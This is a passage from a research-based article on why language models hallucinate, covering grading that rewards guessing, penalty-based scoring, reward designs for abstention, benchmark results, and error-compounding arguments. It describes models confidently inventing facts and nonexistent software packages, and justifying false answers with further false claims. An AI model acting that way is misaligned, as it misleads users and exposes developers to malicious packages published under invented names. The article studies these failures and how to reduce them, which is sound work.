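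The theorem also covers only calibrated models, and post-training can make a model less calibrated. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave to the options in multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those options were right, but afterwards they matched less well. Kalai and Vempala see this as consistent with their theory, in which post-training reduces hallucination but makes the model less calibrated, though they point out that calibration over four options differs from calibration over free text. They do not think that hallucination is inevitable, despite the title of their paper. Kalai and colleagues give the simple counterexample of a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums, and answers everything else with "I don't know".

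### An experimental test

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by building training sets with known singleton rates. They first trained models that predict each item in a sequence from the item before it, using film facts that each listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. This share could rise less than the singleton rate without contradicting the theory because the models also became less calibrated.

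They then trained four small transformers further on invented biographies, and the models also hallucinated less when the data contained fewer singletons. Next, they deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating some biographies. For T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times at the end of training cut hallucination by about 40%. The model became overconfident about the biographies it had seen most, so it wrote those more often and invented fewer. Its accuracy on direct questions leveled off instead of continuing to improve slowly.

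The 40% figure probably does not apply to current chatbots, most of which are closer in design to GPT-2 than to T5. Repetition at the end of training made two GPT-2 models hallucinate more, while repetition at the start reduced their hallucination rate by 8% to 10%. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model might keep bringing up the facts it has seen repeated. Their results support the predicted relationship in small models with artificial data, but do not show how high the singleton rate is in a commercial model's training corpus. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper.

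### Why a new network would leave the floor in place

The proofs depend only on the probabilities a model gives to statements, not on how it computes them. The same lower bound on errors therefore applies to a transformer and to any other network that fits the distribution of text equally well.

The floor does not depend on predicting one word at a time either. The probability of any passage is a product of next-word probabilities, whatever method produced the passage. Kalai and colleagues add that people also speak one word at a time. The floor would still apply to a system that drafted a whole paragraph at once if its developers had trained it to match the same text.

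This argument does not account for limits on computation. Kalai and Vempala accept that a transformer may begin a sentence it cannot finish truthfully, possibly because its computation is limited. The claim that architecture does not matter therefore applies only to the minimum number of errors, and a real model may make many more. If most invented references are among these extra errors, as the theory suggests, a better architecture could remove most of them. The counterexample with the database and the calculator does have a different architecture, but the theorem does not apply to it because it is not trained to imitate text.

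Kalai and colleagues list sources of error besides falsehoods in the training data. Unusual questions, such as whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead, can mislead models. Some tasks, such as breaking strong encryption, need more computation than any practical system has.

### Tests that reward a guess

The floor applies only to base models, so it cannot explain why chatbots still hallucinate after post-training. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to grading. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining never maximizes the expected score on such a test. Abstaining earns zero, while at least one possible answer must have some chance of being right and therefore an expected score above zero. The same holds for a model with web search whenever the search doesn't settle the question.

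*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives a real example from SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. Kalai and his coauthors tested two OpenAI models without telling them how their answers would be scored:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models that only right answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining and scored 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. Its lower accuracy in the table was therefore due to abstaining rather than a lack of knowledge.

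Kalai and colleagues audited ten influential benchmarks to find out how common this kind of grading is. They drew on two popular collections, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, and added SWE-bench, which tests software repair, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Nine of the ten grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some problems, which may include hallucinations, gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer.

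The audit is small, and Kalai and colleagues chose benchmarks for their influence rather than at random. HELM has hundreds of tests, and some accept "I don't know" as an answer. In one, a Christian and a Muslim both flee the scene of a bombing, and the model has to say who probably planted the bomb. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the information given. But such tests get less attention than the headline scores. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more tests for hallucination will change little while the best-known ones reward guessing.

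### Stating the cost of an error

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with a probability p of being right should answer if p − (1 − p)L is above zero, which means that p must be above L/(1 + L). To make it answer only when its confidence is above a threshold t, the penalty must therefore be

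L = t/(1 − t)

A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 gives 3, and a threshold of 0.9 gives 9. The September 2025 text mistakenly lists a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds. The *Nature* version uses the correct values.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. India's engineering and medical entrance exams use them, and the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the penalty, and that established benchmarks should adopt this scoring because developers can ignore a specialist test more easily. If the penalty isn't stated, a model has to guess how cautious to be, and its ranking depends partly on that guess. Claude Fable 5.2's net score of 67 on AA-Omniscience, for example, would fall to about −29 if the penalty for each wrong answer were 9 points instead of 1.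 A model told about the higher penalty could abstain more often and score better.

The *Nature* paper calls a question with stated scoring an "open rubric" and tests the idea with the simple checker described earlier, which makes a model abstain when its two answers disagree. The table gives the average score per question on SimpleQA. For the first two columns of figures, the researchers did not mention the scoring, and wrong answers lost no points. For the last two, they told the models that a wrong answer would lose one point.

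| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with checker | Score with penalty of 1 | With penalty and checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The checker lowers the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. With the penalty, the checker raises all four scores. It would have raised them even if the researchers hadn't told the models about the penalty, so the reversal comes mainly from the penalty itself. Stating the penalty also made the models more careful. Without the checker, GPT-5's score under a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 once the instructions mentioned the scoring, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

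The checker also helped when the instructions set no penalty for errors, but in that case the researchers had it choose the better of two answers instead of abstaining, so the gain is not evidence about abstention. Stating the penalty made the models more cautious, but they still answered far too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the checker, so they would have done better by never answering.

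### How much the theory explains

Most of the simplifications in the proofs are harmless. Kalai and colleagues assume an error-free corpus and a single way of phrasing each fact, and relaxing either assumption should only produce more errors. But they also assume that answers are random and independent, while real facts are often related. For example, someone who knows when a company's founder was born can rule out most founding dates. A model that uses such relationships can judge unseen statements better than chance, which lowers the floor on errors.

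Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show how much depends on this assumption. They find that giving up calibration is not enough for a model to avoid hallucinating. Hallucination depends instead on "innovation", the probability that a model writes something outside its training data. In this framework, a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, and more training data alone cannot prevent it. But a model that correctly adds two numbers it has never seen together also innovates, and the framework does not apply there because the rules of arithmetic determine which unseen statements are true.

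Missing or rare facts also cannot explain every hallucination. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave models descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, followed by a fact that ruled one of them out. They also asked about the relevant facts separately. Across eight model configurations and 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the models saw only the two names as options. Models made many of these errors even though they answered the separate questions correctly. In one everyday question, someone wants to go to a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. On 500 questions of this kind, the error rate was 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek.

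Hu and colleagues think that associations common in the training text, such as short distances with walking, outweigh the details of the question. Their experiments fit this explanation, but they largely assume it in their mathematical model, where the frequencies in the training text determine the choice between the two options. They also count what others would call reasoning errors as hallucinations. Still, their results agree with Kim and colleagues' finding that rewording a question often leads to the right answer. The singleton theorem is consistent with these results because it gives only a minimum error rate, so errors can also have causes other than rare facts.

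### Whether developers follow the leaderboards

The grading argument also depends on developers caring about these scores, and the evidence that they do is indirect. Google and OpenAI report results on many of the audited benchmarks when they announce new models. The *Nature* paper says that developers in effect optimize scores throughout their work, including when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. This is plausible, but neither version of the paper examines what a company rewards in post-training. The experiment with the checker shows which scoring system would favor the checker, but not whether a company would then adopt it.

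Some developers evidently accept lower accuracy in return for fewer errors. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it got fewer SimpleQA questions right than o4-mini, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience in December 2026. Developers can reward abstention in training even if public tests do not, though leaderboards may make this commercially unattractive.

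Human ratings may also lead models to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people who rate answers often prefer confident ones to hedged ones, and that reinforcement learning then teaches models to sound sure. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) treats post-training as a cause of hallucination separate from statistical causes and benchmark design. If ratings are an important cause, new scoring rules for public tests would not be enough. Companies would also have to change how they collect and use ratings.

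Grading has begun to change. The net score on AA-Omniscience penalizes errors, although the instructions to models do not state the exact penalty. The *Nature* paper cites Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 for the same measure. But a test that records abstentions separately can still reward guessing if developers quote only its accuracy, as they often do with SimpleQA. Google did so when it announced Gemini 3.

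Kalai and his coauthors acknowledge a drawback of their proposal. People seldom tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers, so a model that follows stated penalties perfectly could still misjudge the stakes in ordinary conversation. For example, a wrong guess about an acronym is usually harmless, but one about an elevator's capacity might not be. Tests with unstated penalties could measure whether a model recognizes this difference, but their designers would first have to agree on how much harm each error does.

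## The view that scaling and better training will fix it

Some researchers and developers expect hallucination to decline without a new architecture. Larger models store more facts, so they guess less often. Models that reason before they answer can correct some of their own mistakes. Developers can also train a model to decline to answer when it lacks the information.

These effects can work against one another. On AA-Omniscience, a simple identity helps to separate them:

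share of wrong answers = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

A model that gets 60% of questions right, answers half of the rest wrongly and abstains on the other half has a hallucination rate of 50% and is wrong on 20% of all questions. It could halve that 20% by learning more, which would raise its accuracy to 80%, or by abstaining more, which would lower its hallucination rate to 25%. Reasoning can change either accuracy or the hallucination rate.

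### A year of results on AA-Omniscience

In November 2025, GPT-5 at high effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of the questions incorrectly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the same month, had a net score of 13 and an accuracy 14 points above that of Grok 4, which had shared the lead with GPT-5. Its accuracy was therefore about 53%, and a net score of 13 means that it answered about 40% of the questions incorrectly, or about 85% of those it did not get right. Gemini 3 Pro made fewer errors than GPT-5 because it answered more questions correctly, not because it abstained more readily.

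The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 points lower than its predecessor's. Its accuracy hardly changed. Artificial Analysis listed 56% for the old model and 55% for the new one. Because the hallucination rate counts only the questions a model did not get right, which were 45% of the total for the new model, the drop comes to about 17 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. This is good evidence that a leading model can learn to abstain with little loss of accuracy, though the scores don't show what Google changed.

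Models' knowledge then grew quickly. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis' results after its release, 57% at its "xhigh" effort setting. Artificial Analysis later reported 67% accuracy for Claude Fable 5.1 at max effort on the same version of the test. Fable 5.1 had a net score of 43, just below the best score of 44, which GPT-6 Astra reached at high effort. Fable 5.1 was therefore wrong on about 24% of the questions, half as many as GPT-5 a year earlier, though its hallucination rate was still about 73%. If it had guessed as readily as GPT-5, it would have been wrong on about 27%. Higher accuracy therefore accounts for about 22 points of the 25-point fall in wrong answers, and more abstention for only about 3.

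A model can become more accurate by reasoning longer, which improves recall, as well as by storing more knowledge. The two models also come from different companies. Newer training data probably explains little of the gain. Jackson and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of the original questions concerned facts that first became available in 2025.

The benchmark moved to a harder version, 1.1, in October 2026, so scores from before and after the change are not directly comparable. Fable 5.2's accuracy at max effort was 79% on the new version, and Fable 5.1's was 67% on the old one. Because the new version is harder, the real improvement is probably more than 12 points.

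### Why similar models guess at different rates

The leading models still differ greatly in how readily they guess. The table combines results from two Artificial Analysis publications, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% |
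| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | max | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | max | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | max | 59% |

General ability does not explain the differences. At their top effort settings, Carbon and Opus 5.5 score 60 and 59 on the firm's overall index, but Opus is more than four times as likely to answer wrongly when it does not give the right answer. A better model can also guess more than the one it replaces. The Chinese news site Huxiu's article *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) notes that Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon on the overall index, while its hallucination rate rose from 4% to 11%.

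Size does not explain them either. MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion weights judging by its name, had a hallucination rate of 1% on the first version of the test. But a model can know a lot and still have a low rate. When Carbon came out, its net score at high effort was the best of any model.

That leaves post-training as the most likely cause. It may make one model better than another at telling which of its answers are reliable, or it may leave them equally good at this but with different thresholds for answering, so that one answers when it is 20% confident and the other only at 70%. A single hallucination rate cannot distinguish these cases, but researchers could do so by telling the models different penalties for errors and counting how many right answers each loses as it becomes more cautious. Models may also differ in how strictly they follow the test's instruction to admit ignorance,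 in which case the gap between their hallucination rates could be smaller or larger in ordinary conversation.

Developers have disclosed little that would settle the matter. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, lists reducing factual hallucinations, both with and without web browsing, as a training goal, but it does not give the rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Artificial Analysis' November article reports the rates for the GPT-6.2 models but does not explain them.

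Companies now have some commercial reason to reduce guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the model's gains on the overall index partly to fewer hallucinations. Argon at high effort equaled GPT-6 Astra at max effort on that index and scored 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. Abstaining can therefore improve a model's overall ranking, at least where the ranking includes a test that penalizes errors.

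### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to abstain, using the same scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests. In one common method, the model answers the same training question several times. A program scores the answers, compares each score with the group's average, and adjusts the model's weights to make above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely.

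Suppose the model answers a hard question eight times and is right twice, wrong five times and abstains once. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, the average score is 0.25. Abstaining and answering wrongly both score 0.25 below the average, so training discourages them equally. If a wrong answer loses 1 point instead, the average drops to −0.375, and abstaining, which still earns 0, scores above it. The table also shows an easier question, on which the model is right six times, wrong once and abstains once.

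| Question and scoring | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, no penalty | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Hard, penalty of 1 | +1.375 | +0.375 | −0.625 |
| Easy, penalty of 1 | +0.375 | −0.625 | −1.625 |

*Score of each kind of response relative to the group's average.*

With the penalty, training encourages abstention on the hard question and discourages it on the easy one, without anyone telling the model which questions it can answer. But this behavior extends to new questions only if something in the network distinguishes facts it has learned well from facts it has not. The method also requires a model that already abstains sometimes. If all eight attempts are guesses, training has no abstention to reward, so developers may first have to fine-tune the model on examples of "I don't know".

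Another approach lets the model answer every question but makes it state its confidence. Let q be the stated confidence, between 0 and 1, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

y − (q − y)²

The second term, the Brier score, penalizes the distance between confidence and outcome. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, where it is p². An answer with a 30% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.09 if the stated confidence is 30%, but −0.4 if it is 100%. Because p² rises with p, the model also maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

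Replacing the squared penalty with the logarithmic penalty used in pretraining could teach the model to give deliberately wrong answers. Under the logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 30% chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 30% would score about −0.31 on average, while an absurd answer with a stated confidence of zero would score 0. The absurd answer also scores 0 under the squared penalty, but any answer with some chance of being correct scores higher on average if its stated confidence is accurate.

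Mehul Damani, Isha Puri and colleagues tested the squared version in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. They removed some of the relevant passages so the model often lacked information it needed. When rewarded only for correctness, the model was about 63% accurate and had a calibration error of 0.37, meaning that its confidence and accuracy differed by 37 percentage points on average. With the combined reward, it was about 62% accurate and had a calibration error of 0.03.

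The model lost only one point of accuracy, but it still answered every question. The loss is larger when someone uses the model's confidence to decide which answers to withhold. If the model gives 100 answers with a well-calibrated confidence of 40%, withholding them all prevents 60 errors but also removes 40 right answers. Better calibration makes this tradeoff predictable but can't eliminate it, because only more knowledge would turn those 60 errors into right answers.

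In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), Linxin Song, Taiwei Shi and Jieyu Zhao used mathematical problems to show that standard reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct solutions, could cut models' refusal rates by more than 80%. They then made solvable problems unanswerable, for example by deleting necessary information, and rewarded models for answering "I don't know". When such problems made up 10% of the training data, the models largely regained their ability to refuse but lost a little accuracy on solvable problems. They also abstained more appropriately on factual questions, which were not in the training data.

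Both experiments used small models, and a missing premise is easier to notice than a missing memory. But they show that ordinary reinforcement learning can cause overconfidence, and that a modest change to the reward or the data can undo much of it without a new network.

### Training that increases fabrication

Further training can also make a model hallucinate more. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues showed one way this happens in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-M to answer questions about facts from Wikidata, a public database. They first tested which facts the model already knew, so they could vary the share of unfamiliar ones in the training set.

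The model learned the unfamiliar facts more slowly than the others. As it learned them, it made more mistakes about things it had previously known, and these mistakes increased roughly in line with the number of unfamiliar examples it had learned. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that such examples teach a model to produce answers that its existing knowledge does not support. Stopping the training early avoided most of the harm, because the model had learned few of the unfamiliar facts by then.

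The result shows a risk of one kind of post-training, and it weakens the case for scale less than it may appear to. Developers can add facts during pretraining, when the model sees far more text, and use post-training mainly to shape how the model uses them. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the training answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". With this change, longer training did not reduce accuracy on the questions the model answered, although it declined many.

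More prominent counter-evidence came from reasoning models in 2025. OpenAI tested three of them on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, and published the results in its system card for o3 and o4-mini. The hallucination rate here is a share of all questions, not just of those the model did not answer correctly.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
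| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

The newer o3 gave 12 more right answers per 100 questions than o1, and 17 more wrong ones. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both true and false. This is consistent with the figures, since o1 gave neither a right answer nor a hallucination for about 37% of the questions, compared with only 8% for o3. The smaller o4-mini had less knowledge than o1 and guessed more often. OpenAI said that it needed more research to understand the cause.

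In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Polina Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar pattern in models from different developers. They tested 20 models on 20 data sets containing questions that have no answer, lack necessary details or rest on false premises. Training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average, and abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where such training is most common. Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

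People who favor the current design can reply that the problem is the reward used in training. Reasoning models learned mostly from problems with checkable answers, where a wrong answer was penalized no more than giving up. The later GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning model, yet in the SimpleQA tests by Kalai and his coauthors it made far fewer errors than o4-mini, with only slightly fewer right answers.

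Longer reasoning has uneven effects in current models. Artificial Analysis reports that going from high to max effort raises Fable 5.2's accuracy on AA-Omniscience from 77% to 79%, while its share of wrong answers stays at about 12% or 13%. The extra reasoning seems to help the model recall a few more facts without changing how it handles the other questions. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the hallucination rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. Carbon therefore made more false statements when it reasoned longer, unless the extra reasoning also cut the share of questions it failed to get right by almost two-thirds. This may be because a longer chain of reasoning is more likely to produce an answer that seems good enough to give.

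### Model size and software that does not exist

The most detailed evidence on model size comes from *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026), which gave 17 programming models 270 requests that no one could fulfill. Some required something that a theorem rules out, such as counting the distinct items in a stream of any length with a fixed amount of memory. Others named a package (a ready-made piece of software) that nobody had published. The models ranged from 6.7 billion to 671 billion weights, and all were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them.

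One request was for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", a nonexistent package supposedly on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, supplied an installation command, sample code, a list of options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models failed on this request. Such answers are dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious code under the made-up name and wait for developers to install it.

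The table shows how often models of different sizes hallucinated. The last column covers only the JavaScript and Rust packages among the nonexistent software.

| Number of weights | Theoretically impossible | Nonexistent software | JavaScript and Rust packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

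These rates are shares of all responses to each kind of request. Dasu and colleagues count a response as a hallucination if it contains ungrounded code, even if a warning that the task may be impossible comes first. Such warnings accompany 19% of the hallucinations, so the rates somewhat overstate how often models present made-up code as real. A language model judged the responses, and its labels matched human labels on 94% of a sample of 138.

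Larger models did much better on theoretical impossibilities, with a clear correlation with size (−0.71, p = 0.002). The correlation was weaker for nonexistent software and fell just short of statistical significance (−0.47, p = 0.059). This is probably because larger models can learn from the many textbooks and forums that explain why a perfect compression program cannot exist, but hardly anyone writes that a particular package does not exist. A model has to treat an unfamiliar package name as a reason for doubt, which depends more on its ability to abstain than on the facts it has learned.

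The wording of a request often mattered more than its content. Misspelled names of real packages misled models in only 14% of requests, but models invented details in 94% of requests that named a plausible fictional npm package. They hallucinated on 64% of requests phrased as writing internal documentation, compared with 43% of those in which the user claimed to be learning the language. Each request appeared in only one phrasing, so differences between the requests could explain part of that gap, but it remained after Dasu and colleagues adjusted for the kind of task.

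The study does not isolate the effect of size. Its smaller models were often older, and Dasu and colleagues ran all models with up to 32 billion weights in a compressed form that may have impaired them. The cleanest comparison is between two OpenAI models from the same family, gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B. Both hallucinated on 46% of the requests. The larger model's rate was slightly lower on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) but not on nonexistent software (80% against 79%). This pair is also an imperfect test of scale, because each model uses only part of its network for any one token. The larger uses 5.1 billion weights and the smaller 3.6 billion, so they differ much less in active size than in total size.

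Reasoning did not reliably help either. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, a reasoning model, hallucinated on 68% of the requests, while Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which does not reason before answering, did so on 37%. But MiniMax-M3, which had the best overall result, does reason at length. It hallucinated on 31% of the requests for nonexistent software, far below the 61% average for its size group.

The drawback for MiniMax-M3 was missing answers. On 28 of 361 prompts, it reached its limit of 16,384 tokens before answering, and 8 of those prompts were ordinary tasks with a solution. When Dasu and colleagues raised the limit to 131,072 tokens and tried the 28 again, five still got no answer. A user with a time limit would receive nothing in such cases, even where the model had been about to refuse correctly.

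The strongest models in the study were also more likely to warn the user before writing the ungrounded code, with warnings accompanying 29% of the hallucinations from the three best models but only 4% of those from the two oldest. In these cases the output already included the relevant doubt, and further training could teach the model to stop at the warning. The models have room to be more cautious, since all 17 together wrongly refused only 1 of 1,547 solvable tasks.

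The test included none of the leading closed models, so the 85% figure does not describe Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Those models may recognize more packages and may be better trained in when to refuse. But a finished model's training data contains no record that a package was published or removed yesterday. If the model cannot check the registry, scale and training can at most get it to answer that it can't tell whether such a package exists.

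## The view that word-by-word generation is at fault

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that neither scale nor better training can cure hallucination, because the fault lies in writing one token at a time. LeCun, then at Meta and New York University, set out the argument in a 2024 Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*. Picture every possible text as a path through a tree that branches at each token. The correct answers to a question take up only a small part of the tree. Suppose that each new token has an independent probability e of leaving that part, and that no later token can return to it. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

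P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.01 and n is 200 (about 150 words), only 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13% of answers would be correct, and at 1,000 tokens almost none would be. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". At a seminar in September 2025, he still described such models as doomed, according to the trade news site PPC Land.

The result is very sensitive to e. If e is 0.001, 82% of 200-token answers are correct. Half of answers are correct at a length of about 0.69/e tokens, which is 69 tokens for an error rate of 1% and 690 for 0.1%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to argue for scale, since a model that makes a tenth as many errors per step can complete tasks ten times as long.

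### Whether errors are constant and permanent

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions three assumptions: that every token has the same chance of error, that errors are independent, and that a model cannot recover from them. LeCun has also called independence a strong assumption, in a 2024 interview that Sawtell-Rickson (2025) discusses in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

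Independence matters less than the other two. The chance of an answer with no errors is always the product of the chances of getting each token right, given that everything before it was right. The formula therefore requires only a constant error rate, and real error rates vary widely. Once a model has written the first half of a familiar name, it is nearly certain to get the second half right. Suppose a 200-token answer has only ten tokens where a wrong choice would make it false, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong. The answer will then be correct about 90% of the time.

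Whether an error is permanent depends on what counts as a correct answer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formalizes the compounding argument under the explicit assumption that later tokens never undo an error. This assumption holds if the model must reproduce a text exactly, but not if the model can notice a mistake while reasoning and the user needs only the final answer to be right.

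*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes a common defense of next-token prediction. Any distribution over texts, even one that contains only correct answers, can be written as a product of next-token probabilities, so some next-token predictor would match it perfectly. Generating text word by word therefore does not make errors unavoidable, though training may not find such a predictor.

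Sinha and colleagues tested both assumptions on a task that requires no factual recall. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. When the models answered without reasoning beforehand, nearly all got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. The models also became less accurate from turn to turn, even when the researchers checked only whether a model had added correctly to its previous total.

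To find out why, the researchers replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion weights were almost perfect after an error-free history, but errors still made them less accurate.

The error rate is therefore not constant, and in these models it changes in a way that worsens LeCun's problem. But Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did equally well at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all right or all wrong. These models also write one token at a time. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trains them to complete the task rather than produce a likely continuation. The models also have no access to their reasoning from earlier turns, so they may approach each turn afresh.

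In another test, models had to add many numbers in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could handle no more than six. GPT-5, which reasoned first, handled 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy. If errors were permanent and equally likely at every step, that accuracy would require an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 per number, and a lower rate per token.

Software around a model can also catch errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that splits a task into single steps and samples answers to each step until one leads by a set number of votes. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) recounts that MAKER completed a million-step task with no observed errors. Suppose that each vote has a 90% chance of being right, votes are independent, all wrong votes go to the same answer, and the winner needs a lead of eight. A wrong answer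 then wins about once in 43 million steps, so a million-step task succeeds about 98% of the time.

Voting works only if errors differ from one sample to the next. If a model gives the same wrong birthday every time, voting will select it. Longer reasoning will not help either, unless the model has information that conflicts with the date. The experiments refute the claim that errors must build up until a long answer fails, but they involve tasks in which the model has all the information it needs.

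### When one false claim leads to another

A mistake can also lead a model to make further false claims to support it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. The models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" before working out the answer, and then justified what they had said. GPT-4, for example, wrote that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. When the researchers asked separately whether 13 is a factor, it correctly answered no. In such separate checks, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 87%, so most of them did not come from a lack of knowledge.

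When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, the models made no errors on the senator questions, and their error rates fell to at most 10% on the prime number questions and 30% on the flight questions. However, about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a false claim that it could recognize as false when asked about it separately. Both models are old, and developers have since trained models to reason before answering.

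In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) looked for snowballing in long factual answers by models from three open-weight families, with reasoning switched off. Claude split each answer into claims and used web search to mark each one as supported or unsupported. Chakrabarti then compared the hazard, the chance that the next claim is unsupported, after supported and unsupported claims. The table shows the results for answers that contained both kinds, which excludes topics a model had no information about.

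| Model | Hazard after a supported claim | Hazard after an unsupported claim | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable, but both hazards fall as the models grow. From 1.7 billion weights upward, the gap between them stays at about 20 percentage points. As the starting hazard shrinks, the same gap produces a higher ratio. Larger models also did better throughout an answer. On one set of prompts, about 11% of Qwen3-32B's claims were unsupported at the start of an answer and roughly 28% at the end, compared with 63% and 72% for Qwen3-0.6B.

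These figures alone do not show that one false claim causes the next. Writers often begin with well-known facts and move on to obscure ones, and neighboring claims may be about the same difficult subject. In either case, unsupported claims would cluster even if earlier mistakes had no effect on later claims.

Clustering also does not make LeCun's formula more accurate. The formula gives the chance that an answer has no errors, and snowballing begins only after the first error. For a given overall error rate, clustering makes flawless answers more common. Across all of Qwen3-8B's answers, the chance that a claim was unsupported was 23% after a supported claim and 65% after an unsupported one. If each claim depended only on the one before, about 40% of claims would be unsupported in the long run, and 21% of five-claim passages would have no errors, compared with 8% if errors were independent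 at the same overall rate.

To test for a causal effect, Chakrabarti ran a larger model from the same family alongside the one writing the answer. At each step, both models computed probabilities for the next token. Their disagreement about a candidate token x is

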